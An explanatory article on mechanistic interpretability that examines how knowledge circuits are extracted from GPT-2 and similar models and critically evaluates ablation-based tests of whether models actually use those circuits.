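# Testing whether language models use the knowledge circuits found in them

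## What a knowledge circuit is and what it means for a model to use one

A knowledge circuit is a small part of a language model's internal computation that researchers have identified as responsible for recalling a fact, or a kind of fact, such as which language people speak in a given country. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by tracing the calculations inside it. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* and extracted such circuits from GPT-2 and TinyLlama, two families of small language model. They then asked whether the model uses these circuits when it answers, which extraction alone could not show. "Use" covers several claims, and each needs its own kind of test.

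### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 and TinyLlama, like most current language models, are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector at the last word of a prompt can include information computed at an earlier word. MLPs transform the vector at each position separately.

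No component overwrites the vector that it receives. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. For layer $l$ the total is

$$R_l = R_{l-1} + \sum_j A_{l,j} + M_l, \qquad R_0 = I,$$

where $I$ is the input embedding, $A_{l,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $l$, and $M_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model's prediction is the token with the highest score.

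Because the residual stream is a sum, we can represent the whole model as a graph. Its nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge from an earlier node to a later one represents what the earlier node contributes to the later node's input. For example, deleting the edge from head 7 of layer 14 in GPT-2 medium (written L14H7) to the MLP of layer 17 removes the head's contribution from that MLP's input, but every other component that receives the contribution still does. The complete graph has an edge between every pair of nodes except heads in the same layer, which do not feed each other. A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes and edges together perform some task.

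To study how a model recalls a fact, researchers write the fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, official language, French). They put the subject and relation into a prompt, "The official language of France is", and look at the token the model predicts next. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses the usual operational rule that a model knows a fact if it can predict the correct answer. The rule makes knowledge easy to measure, but it limits every finding to one short answer after one short prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that most circuit-discovery methods still explain the production of a specific token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to explain this way.

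### Ablation, activation patching and the logit lens

Almost all the evidence about knowledge circuits comes from three techniques.

Ablation replaces the output of a component, or the signal along one edge, with something uninformative, usually zero or the component's average output. The researcher then compares the model's predictions before and after. Yao and colleagues ablated two kinds of head from the circuit for the fact that France's official language is French. A mover head carries information from the subject's position ("France") to the last position in the prompt. Removing one raised the probabilities of "Italian", "English" and "Spanish", as if the model still had the information that the answer was a language but had lost the information about the country. A relation head attends to the words that name the relation ("official language") and writes tokens related to it. Removing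 one raised the probabilities of filler words such as "a" and "that". The contrast between these results rests on a single prompt.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Suppose that a researcher runs GPT-2 on "The official language of Japan is", saves the output of one head, and inserts it into a run on the prompt about France. If "Japanese" becomes more likely, the head's output carries something about the country. If nothing changes, then either the head carries nothing of the sort or the later components ignore it. Barez and colleagues write the effect of patching a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

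$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is a measure of performance such as the score of the right answer, and $\tilde{h}_S$ is the value put in. With zero or an average in that place, the same formula describes ablation, so the two techniques differ mainly in what the researcher substitutes. A null result can be informative too. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, counted a head as a relation head if its direct contribution to the output drew more than ten times as much on the relation's tokens as on the subject's. When they patched the top few of these heads, performance did not fall on average, and they concluded that the heads do not meaningfully depend on the subject, even indirectly. Their preliminary results suggest that the heads' direct effect on the output is less independent of the subject in larger models.

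The logit lens shows which tokens a model would favor if its computation stopped at an intermediate layer. It applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate vector to get a ranking of tokens, without changing the run. On the prompt about France, Yao and colleagues found that "French" reached the top of the ranking at the last token position after the layer 17 MLP, and that its probability then rose further. When they applied the lens to single heads, the output of L14H13, a relation head, gave "language" and "Language", while the output of L14H7, a mover head, already included "French".

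Readings like these are easy to over-interpret. The lens assumes that a vector halfway through the model has the format that the output matrix expects, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch in format hampers their analysis of early layers. Barez and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the lens is correlational. It recovers information present in a vector, but the rest of the model may not use it.

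### From knowledge neurons to a three-step account of recall

Work on where transformers keep facts began with individual neurons. Dai and colleagues studied BERT, an older transformer that fills in a missing word. They scored each neuron in the MLPs by its contribution to the correct answer and kept only those that recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31 percent. Zeroing neurons chosen simply for being active lowered the probability by only 1.5 percent.

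The knowledge neurons therefore did influence the model's answers, and fairly selectively. But a 29 percent cut leaves most of the probability intact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a handful of neurons stores the fact. The method also examined only MLP neurons at the position of the missing word, so it could not show how information about the subject reached that position.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, turned to that route. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 (in its version with 1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly, and a similar number for GPT-J, a model with six billion. Their account of recall has three steps:

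1. **The subject is enriched.** In the early layers, the MLPs load the position of the subject's last token with many associated attributes. Read through the logit lens, GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" yields "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens at this position also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the early MLPs' updates there cut that share by about 88 percent, against less than 30 percent for the attention layers.
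2. **The relation is passed on.** Information from the words that express the relation travels to the last position. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to those words, across a window of layers, the probability of the answer fell by 35 to 45 percent. The critical layers for this came earlier than the critical layers for the subject.
3. **The attribute is extracted.** Attention heads in the upper layers pull the requested attribute out of the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject at this stage lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. In GPT-2, the update from at least one attention layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token in 68 percent of prompts.

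The third step does more than copy, because at the moment of extraction the right attribute ranked about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's vector, and the attention update put it first. Geva and colleagues also tested whether the third step depends on the first. Using a form of patching within a single run, they fed later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers instead of the enriched ones. This made extraction up to 50 percent less frequent.

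The evidence for enrichment and extraction relies on logit-lens-style readings, which Geva and colleagues call an approximation. Their blocking method can also miss information that has already moved between positions in earlier layers, so they blocked several layers at once. They tested only prompts that the model answered correctly, and found no extraction by attention in nearly a third of them. The three steps describe how the model usually reaches a correct answer, but it may also reach one in other ways.

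Yao and colleagues then treated heads, MLPs and the connections between them as one object. They built each circuit by deleting edges whose removal barely affected the answer. Their account of recall partly agrees with the three-step account. They interpret L14H7 as a head that extracts the answer from the subject's position, as Geva and colleagues would expect, rather than one that only delivers "France" for a later MLP to convert into "French". But they found that the correct answer rose in rank gradually through the early and middle layers, whereas the three-step account places extraction in the later ones.

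### Four meanings of "use"

In section 6 of their paper, Yao and colleagues check whether the circuits they found are "actually utilized by the model when it employs knowledge". In an appendix, they raise the alternative that the model relies on shortcuts. One such shortcut might involve relation heads, which promote many plausible answers based only on the wording of the relation. A model could therefore rank "French" highly for a question about official languages without using anything it has stored about France.

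To say that a model uses a circuit may mean that the circuit is sufficient, or able to produce the answer by itself. Researchers test sufficiency by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the full model's performance remains. A good score shows that the circuit can produce the answer, but not that the intact model produces it that way, because the ablation disables every competing route and puts the circuit in conditions that ordinary prompts never create.

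A different claim is that the model needs the circuit. To test this, researchers remove the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and check whether the answer disappears. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the damage with that from removing random components of matched size. They also recommend measuring the effect on other tasks, since some components are necessary for everything. For example, removing the input embedding makes the model lose every fact, but the embedding isn't a circuit for any particular fact. The test can also miss a circuit that the model uses. If a model has two routes to the same fact, removing just one may do little harm, even though both were active and either might pass a test of sufficiency.

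"Use" can also mean that the circuit carries the answer in an ordinary run, with nothing ablated. This is perhaps the most natural sense of the word and the hardest to test. The logit lens and attention patterns leave the run unchanged, but they show only what information is present. Finding what causes the answer takes an intervention, which changes the run. The best available compromise is an interchange test, which patches the circuit's values from a prompt about Japan into a prompt about France and checks whether the model then gives the answer for Japan. Unlike zeros, those values come from the model's normal operation. But no ordinary prompt produces the circuit's values for Japan alongside the rest of the model's values for France, so a researcher still has to argue from the altered run to the unaltered one.

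The last claim is that the circuit accounts for behaviour it was not fitted to. The easier test is to try it on further facts of the same relation. Harder tests check whether a circuit built from correct answers also explains the model's mistakes, its improvement when the prompt includes a worked example, or its handling of the same fact in reverse. Yao and colleagues validated their circuits on hallucination, in-context learning and reversed relations, so their argument that the model uses its circuits depends mostly on this claim. The evidence is stronger when a researcher fixes the circuit before predicting the new behaviour, because the prediction could turn out wrong. Extracting a fresh circuit for the new behaviour and looking for resemblances is a much weaker test, since two circuits can share many components without doing the same thing.

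## How a knowledge circuit is extracted and tested on its own

Before applying their circuits to hallucination, in-context learning and reversed relations, Yao and colleagues had to find the circuits and check that each could recall facts with the rest of the model switched off. To find the circuits, they used ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts from the model's complete graph and deletes every edge whose removal barely reduces performance on a chosen task.

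### Deleting edges one at a time

For the fact that France's official language is French, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input, so that the search begins with the last layers.
2. Pick an edge that enters the current node and set the signal along it to zero.
3. Run "The official language of France is" through the altered graph and measure how far the log-probability of "French" falls:
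$$S(e) = \log p_{G}(o \mid s, r) - \log p_{G \setminus e}(o \mid s, r),$$
where $s$, $r$ and $o$ are the subject, relation and object, $G$ is the graph with edge $e$ in place, and $G \setminus e$ is the graph without it.
4. If $S(e)$ is below a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Go on to the next edge, using the reduced graph, until every edge has had its turn. The edges that survive form the circuit.

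Yao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 to find a suitable circuit size for each type of knowledge. At 0.01, ACDC deletes an edge if the right answer loses less than about 1 percent of its probability. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, so a difference in size between two circuits may partly reflect the threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which also uses ACDC, notes that a higher threshold lets the circuit's output differ more from the full model's.

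Small losses can also add up. The formula in the paper compares each altered graph with the full model, but the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues describe compares it with the graph left after earlier deletions. With that algorithm, a hundred deletions that each lower the answer's probability by just under 1 percent would all pass, but together they would lower it by more than 60 percent. This may be why some circuits did badly even on the facts that Yao and colleagues used to build them.

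The choice of score matters. Yao and colleagues scored edges by the log-probability of the right answer. Conmy and colleagues preferred the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from the model's. To do well on KL divergence, a circuit has to imitate the model, including its mistakes, while the log-probability score only requires it to give the right answer a high probability.

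Conmy and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the result. They ran ACDC on tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand, and rated how well it recovered the known edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly chance. In one task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name. In another, it completes a date range with a later year. ACDC scored 0.87 and 0.85 on these tasks when it used KL divergence and replaced the deleted signals with values from a different prompt. It scored 0.45 and 0.49 with zero ablation and a metric based on the right answer, which is closer to what Yao and colleagues did. On a third task, completing the documentation of Python code, it still scored above 0.9.

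The comparison is imperfect. Conmy and colleagues suspect that the hand-made circuits include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Their scores for those two tasks also compared right answers with wrong ones, whereas Yao and colleagues scored only the right answer. Nobody had a hand-made circuit for official languages to check ACDC against, so the case for the knowledge circuits depends on how they behave.

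### One fact or one relation

Yao and colleagues define a knowledge circuit for a single triplet, but for their main test they built one circuit per relation, using many facts. The example command in their published code uses 20 country-capital pairs and a threshold of 0.01.

ACDC then averages the score over all the facts, which favors edges that the facts share. Suppose an edge matters only for France, and deleting it cuts the probability of "French" by 17 percent. Averaged over 20 countries, $S(e)$ is a little over 0.009, so ACDC deletes the edge. A circuit built this way is probably closer to a general mechanism for answering questions about official languages than to the place where the model stores its knowledge of France.

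Testing edges individually is also slow, taking one to two days to find a circuit for one type of knowledge in GPT-2 medium. Yao and colleagues later added a faster method to their code, EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of all the edges from gradients and takes three or four minutes on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. The faster method may produce less accurate circuits. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters, the ACDC circuits kept 79 to 99 percent of the full model's accuracy and the EAP-IG circuits only 2 to 15 percent. Those circuits were found with a different kind of ablation, so the percentages may not apply to knowledge circuits.

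### The circuit for "French"

Yao and colleagues' worked example concerns a single fact, France's official language, in GPT-2 medium. The path they describe begins with L7H14, a relation head whose output includes the names of languages, such as "Arabic". This head supplies most of the input that activates L14H7, the mover head that attends to "France". L14H7 has an edge to the MLP of layer 17 (MLP17) and another straight to the output. MLP17 also receives edges from L14H13, the relation head that writes "language", and from L15H0. "French" reaches the top of the ranking after MLP17, and later heads, including L18H14 (a relation head) and L20H6 (a mover head), raise its probability further.

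In this path, relation heads seem to supply the kind of answer, and mover heads the answer for the particular country. The ablations of a mover head and a relation head are consistent with this. Yao and colleagues hypothesize that L7H14 may act as a signal that activates the mover head L14H7, but they say this needs further investigation.

They had another reason to think that L14H7 extracts the answer rather than just delivering the subject. If it delivered "France", we might expect that word to appear at the last position before "French" does, but the probability of "France" stayed near zero there in every layer. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from the logit lens, which would miss "France" if it were present in a form that the output matrix does not translate back into the word.

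Several of these heads also appear in circuits for other kinds of facts. L7H14 is in the circuit for official currencies, and L21H12 is in the circuits for the country a city is in, the birthplace a name suggests, and a country's language. Yao and colleagues suggest we could think of them as topic heads. If the same heads serve many countries and several relations, we can't tell from a list of heads what distinguishes the model's knowledge of France from its knowledge of Germany. The difference has to lie in the information the heads carry, or in the MLPs.

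Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't resolve circuits any more finely than this. Their graph treats each MLP as a single node, though an MLP in GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 neurons, and Dai and colleagues had traced individual facts in BERT to about four neurons each. Yao and colleagues also say they don't know why the components in a circuit become active, and in a talk on the paper they added that some components still need interpreting. Their reliance on the logit lens is a further problem because they consider it least reliable in the lower layers, which they found circuits draw on most heavily.

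### The standalone test

To test whether a circuit can recall facts by itself, Yao and colleagues kept its edges, set all the others to zero, and ran prompts through what was left. They did this in GPT-2 medium for 14 relations, using the facts that had gone into each circuit and a held-out set of about the same size. Their measure was Hit@10, the share of facts for which the right answer is among the ten tokens that the model ranks highest:

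$$\text{Hit@10} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{rank}(o_i) \le 10].$$

Here $N$ is the number of test facts. The paper's formula divides by the vocabulary size instead, which must be a mistake. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a perfect score on a dozen facts would be 0.0002.

The paper calls this a test of "completeness". Most researchers would call it a test of faithfulness, and reserve "completeness" for the stronger claim that a circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. A circuit could pass the standalone test and still leave out half of what the model uses.

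The full model averaged 0.98 and the circuits 0.73 on the facts used to build the circuits. The model averaged 0.44 and the circuits 0.47 on held-out facts. Random connected circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on every relation. The table below gives the results by relation. Its last column shows the share of the whole dataset for which GPT-2 medium has the right answer in its top ten, calculated from counts in the paper's appendix.

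| Relation | Edges in circuit | Build facts: model | Build facts: circuit | Held-out facts: model | Held-out facts: circuit | Whole dataset: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective antonym | 573 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Word's first letter | 432 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Word's last letter | 230 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Object superclass | 102 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
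| Fruit inside colour | 433 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Work location | 422 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Name and religion | 423 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
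| Occupation and age | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Occupation and gender | 226 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Name and birthplace | 276 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Average | | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Yao and colleagues say that less than 10 percent of the graph keeps over 70 percent of the model's performance. They seem to understate how small the circuits are. If we count edges as the paper describes them, GPT-2 medium has about 81,000, and even the largest circuit here has less than 1 percent of them. It is impressive that the model can recall anything with only a few hundred edges and everything else set to zero, so ACDC clearly finds edges that matter.

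The random circuits are a weak comparison, though. A few hundred edges drawn at random from 81,000 will hardly ever include a working route from the prompt to a sensible answer, which is presumably why these circuits scored zero even on relations with only a few possible answers. Their failure rules out the idea that any small subgraph would work, but showing that the circuit for official languages is specific to that relation would require a comparison with the circuit for another relation.

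The averages also hide a wide spread across relations. On held-out facts, the circuit matched the model for five relations, fell below it for four and beat it for five. The typical gap between circuit and model was 0.24 in either direction, but the averages differ by only 0.03 because the gaps nearly cancel. On the colour of a fruit's inside, the circuit scored 0.13 against the model's 0.93. It scored only 0.20 on the facts used to build it, so the problem began with the extraction rather than with a failure to generalize. Some of the matches also mean little, such as the one for capital cities, where the circuit and the model both scored 0.00.

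Hit@10 is a lenient measure, especially for relations with few possible answers. The model's held-out score on first letters was 0.36, slightly below the 0.38 expected from picking ten different letters at random. For languages, a circuit could score well by ranking ten widely spoken languages at the top for every country. A circuit with no working mover head might do this, since removing the mover head in the France example made other languages more likely. Counting only the top-ranked token would have made this shortcut much less effective.

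### When the circuit beats the model

Yao and colleagues mark five relations on which the circuit did better than the model on held-out facts. The largest difference was for countries' languages, where the model scored 0.16 and the circuit scored 0.75. They suggest that the circuits contain the relevant knowledge and that "noise from other components" interferes with the model's performance.

This could be true. A model might store a fact but fail to produce it because other components make a different token more likely, and removing those components would then uncover the fact. That would be an interesting finding about what the model stores, but it would be evidence against the circuit being what the model uses to answer. When the circuit gives the right answer and the model doesn't, the circuit is not reproducing the model on that item, and something outside the circuit must have helped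 to decide the model's answer. This must happen for at least 59 percent of the held-out facts about countries' languages. Where the scores are equal, we can't tell how often it happens, because a circuit and a model that each score 0.42 might succeed on different names.

The extraction method could also produce such rises by itself. If a component lowers the probability of the right answer, deleting its edges raises that probability, so $S(e)$ is negative and ACDC deletes them at any positive threshold, whether the component is noise or a regular part of the model's computation. Conmy and colleagues had warned that a score based on the task "can be over-optimized", so that the circuit performs the task more strongly than the model does, and they regarded such a circuit as inaccurate. In the name-completion task, the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one by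 about 4 on average, but some of the small circuits that ACDC and similar methods found had a gap of more than 15. GPT-2 small also has heads that regularly work against the right name in this task, and ACDC never recovered them when it used this gap as its score.

Yao and colleagues' results show a sign of the same thing. The antonym circuit scored 1.00 on the facts used to build it, while the model scored only 0.80 on them. ACDC had selected the circuit's edges for their effect on the right answers to these same prompts.

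The model's held-out scores also seem inconsistent with the paper's appendix. There, GPT-2 medium has the right language in its top ten for all 24 countries in the dataset, and the right capital for all 24. Any sample of those countries should therefore give the model a score of 1.00, yet its held-out scores are 0.16 and 0.00. Perhaps the wording of the prompts or the scoring differed. The choice of held-out countries can't explain the gap, because the model knows the facts for all of them. For some other relations it might, since the held-out sets may contain more of the facts that the model doesn't know.

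The rises depend on the model's low held-out scores. If we instead compare the circuits' held-out results with the model's rate on the whole dataset, four of the five rises become falls, and only the one for people's native languages remains. The samples are also small. An even split of 24 countries leaves at most 12 in the held-out set, so the jump from 0.16 to 0.75 would be a difference of about seven countries.

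It should be possible to test which explanation is right. If the circuit holds real knowledge that noise obscures, its top answer should change to the correct language for each country. If it only promotes languages in general, it should list mostly the same ten languages for France, Japan and Brazil. Rebuilding the circuits with KL divergence would show how much of the improvement comes from scoring edges by the right answer. Checking whether the circuits reproduce the model's wrong answers would show whether they imitate the model or just do the task.

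## Ablation tests of sufficiency and necessity

The standalone test is one of several ways to check a circuit by ablation. Researchers developed most of the others on GPT-2 small, using a name-completion task that involves no stored facts. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. It evaluates the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and most later tests build on these criteria.

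### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $m$ be a score on the task, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. (A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities.) Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit with the components $K$ ablated. The circuit is faithful if $m(C)$ is close to $m(M)$.

It is complete if the two still match after the same damage to both. That is, for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

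$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small.}$$

Suppose that either of two heads can supply "French", and a researcher's circuit includes only one of them. The circuit may be perfectly faithful, but we can show that it is incomplete by ablating that head in both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then fails, while the model still works because it can use the other head.

A minimal circuit has no passengers. For every component $v$ in it, there is some subset $K$ of the other components such that

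$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

The subset matters because a head can appear useless while its duplicate is working. Ablating the duplicate first shows the head's effect.

Nobody can fully check completeness for a sizable circuit, because it has too many subsets to test. A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and a knowledge circuit with 329 edges, like the one for countries' languages, has about $10^{99}$. Necessity is a weaker criterion but much easier to test, since the researcher only has to run the circuit's complement (everything else in the model). *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) explains that a complete circuit must be both sufficient and necessary, since nothing relevant lies outside it. But a circuit, such as the whole model, can be sufficient and necessary without being minimal.

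Chang and Bergen ran both tests on a task simpler than factual recall, predicting the next token from the current token alone. They searched for small sets of parameters that could do this, and in Pythia 1B, 0.17 percent of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough. The subnetwork's surprisal for each token (the negative log of the probability it assigned) had a correlation of 0.96 with the surprisal calculated from how often each token actually follows another. Ablating the subnetwork hurt the model's predictions about as much as ablating a slightly larger set chosen to preserve the model's overall performance. Ablating a random set of the same size, spread the same way across the model's parts, had almost no effect.

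That is good evidence that the subnetwork matters, though it was sufficient for predicting from a single token and necessary for a different behaviour, predicting text in general. We should be more cautious about sufficiency because, with no limit on size, the same search found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.90 in a copy of Pythia 1B whose weights were random. An untrained model has learned no word statistics, so the search must have assembled a mechanism out of the model's parts. We can't tell from a sufficiency score alone whether a search has assembled a mechanism or found one that was already there. The danger is probably smaller for ACDC, which chooses among thousands of edges rather than hundreds of millions of individual parameters.

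### Normalised faithfulness

A circuit's score means little without two reference points: the score of the full model and the score with every component ablated. Normalised faithfulness puts the circuit on a scale between them:

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{empty}}}.$$

Suppose $m$ is the logit of "French" minus the logit of "German", and the model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated model scores 0.5. A circuit that scores 3.3 has $F = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8$, so it recovers 80 percent of the preference for "French" that full ablation removes.

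A circuit that scores 5.4 has $F = 4.9 / 3.5 = 1.4$. This isn't better than 1, because the circuit no longer reproduces the model.

Averages can hide such errors. Suppose the model scores 4.0 on both France and Japan, the empty circuit scores 0.5 on both, and the circuit scores 7.5 on France and 0.5 on Japan. The circuit's faithfulness is then 2 for France and 0 for Japan, which averages to a perfect 1 even though the circuit recovered nothing for Japan.

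The formula can also give misleading values when the model scores about the same as the baseline. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives examples from a small Llama model answering multiple-choice questions about marketing. The score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, and the baseline is the model's score when a generic request for an answer replaces the question. On one question the model scored -0.04, the baseline was -0.16 and the circuit scored 0.10, so a difference of 0.14 between circuit and model gave a faithfulness of 2.15. On another, the model did better without the question (0.39) than with it (0.17). The circuit scored only 0.09, but because the denominator was negative, its faithfulness was 1.32, which would normally mean that it had outscored the model.

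### Six choices behind every ablation

Two researchers can test the same circuit on the same prompts and get different values of $F$, because there are many ways to "ablate everything outside the circuit". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together define an ablation. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices. The table shows the choices made in the main faithfulness tests of the indirect-object circuit and the knowledge circuits.

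| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Part of the graph to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or a value from another prompt | Average | Zero |
| Token positions | All, or those outside a specified set | Specified | All |
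| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore a damaged one | Damage | Damage |
| Target | The circuit or its complement | Complement | Complement |

Some seemingly small choices change the test considerably. For instance, ablating a node amounts to ablating every edge that leaves it. The direction of patching also matters. If we run the model on a prompt about Japan and insert the circuit's values from a run on France, information about France can leak out along edges outside the circuit. Running the model on France and corrupting everything outside the circuit prevents this, because information about France can then travel only through the circuit.

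Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues rescored the same circuit using other ablation methods and got values from below 0 to above 100 percent. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using values from other prompts instead of averages tended to lower it, as did ablating at every token position. Perhaps the most awkward result was a median well over 100 percent when they ablated edges at the specified positions, the method that best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit.

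Even details that papers often leave out changed the score. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and it was higher for sentences that name the recipient second rather than first. It also rose when Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, instead of averaging the scores first. The percentages for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts.

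Miller and colleagues also tested a factual recall circuit. In an earlier study, Neel Nanda and colleagues had traced how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The circuit did far better when Miller and colleagues replaced everything outside it with averages than when they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Those values carried the other sport, so the circuit never gave the right answer, although guessing would be right a third of the time. This shows that a recall circuit's score can depend almost entirely on the replacement value. The result doesn't refute the original work, which aimed to locate the recall rather than to find a full circuit.

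Miller and colleagues argue that there is usually no single correct ablation, because the ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from code, so the true algorithm is known. One of these models computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's signal with zero removes that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit, whereas replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, so the edge can be left out. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the right answer with the same kind of ablation the algorithms used.

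For the prompt "The official language of France is", a circuit tested with zero ablation has to supply everything that leads to "French", including the fact that the answer should be a language. If the replacement values come from "The official language of Japan is", the rest of the model still indicates a language, and the circuit only has to supply what distinguishes France from Japan. Relation heads would probably drop out of the circuit, because they write much the same thing for both countries. Yao and colleagues used zeros, so their circuits supply both the type of answer and the specific language, and their scores don't separate how well the circuits do each. Zeros also tend to take the model further from its normal operation than values from another prompt do.

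Small changes in the prompts can matter as much as changes in the ablation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applies EAP, a fast gradient-based method, to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and scores each circuit on several versions of the prompts. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences, -0.41 when the sentences included filler text, and -0.62 when they mentioned a third person. Most of the circuits did poorly even on the prompts used to find them, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found weak circuits with fast gradient-based methods. The results are therefore better evidence about the method than about whether GPT-2 has a single circuit for the task.

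### Testing circuits against chance

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tried to use statistical tests, rather than judgement, to decide whether a circuit's faithfulness of, say, 0.7 is impressive. They applied the tests to two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. Three of those four were for the indirect-object, later-year and Python documentation tasks that Conmy and colleagues had also used. The fourth was an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

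Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. A circuit passes if the data don't reject this.
- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that the complement's scores are statistically independent of the full model's. If the circuit does all the work, what remains after its removal should carry no information about how well the model does on a given prompt. Again, a circuit passes if the null hypothesis survives.
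- **Minimality.** Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, delete an edge from that path, and record how much the score changes. Thousands of repetitions show how much an irrelevant edge typically matters. The null hypothesis for each real edge is that deleting it changes the score more than deleting 90 percent of these irrelevant ones would. A circuit fails if the data reject this for any edge, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

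They also used more flexible tests, which compare the circuit with random circuits. For partial necessity, the null hypothesis is that removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random one at most 90 percent of the time, so a circuit passes this test if the null is rejected. The random circuits can come from the whole model or only from the parts outside the circuit.

| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | Python documentation | Indirect object | Later year |
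|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the complement | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the whole model | Not reported | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

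It is unclear whether the Python documentation circuit is minimal. The paper's main results list it as minimal, but an appendix reports that it failed the test and that fewer than half of its edges could be distinguished from irrelevant ones.

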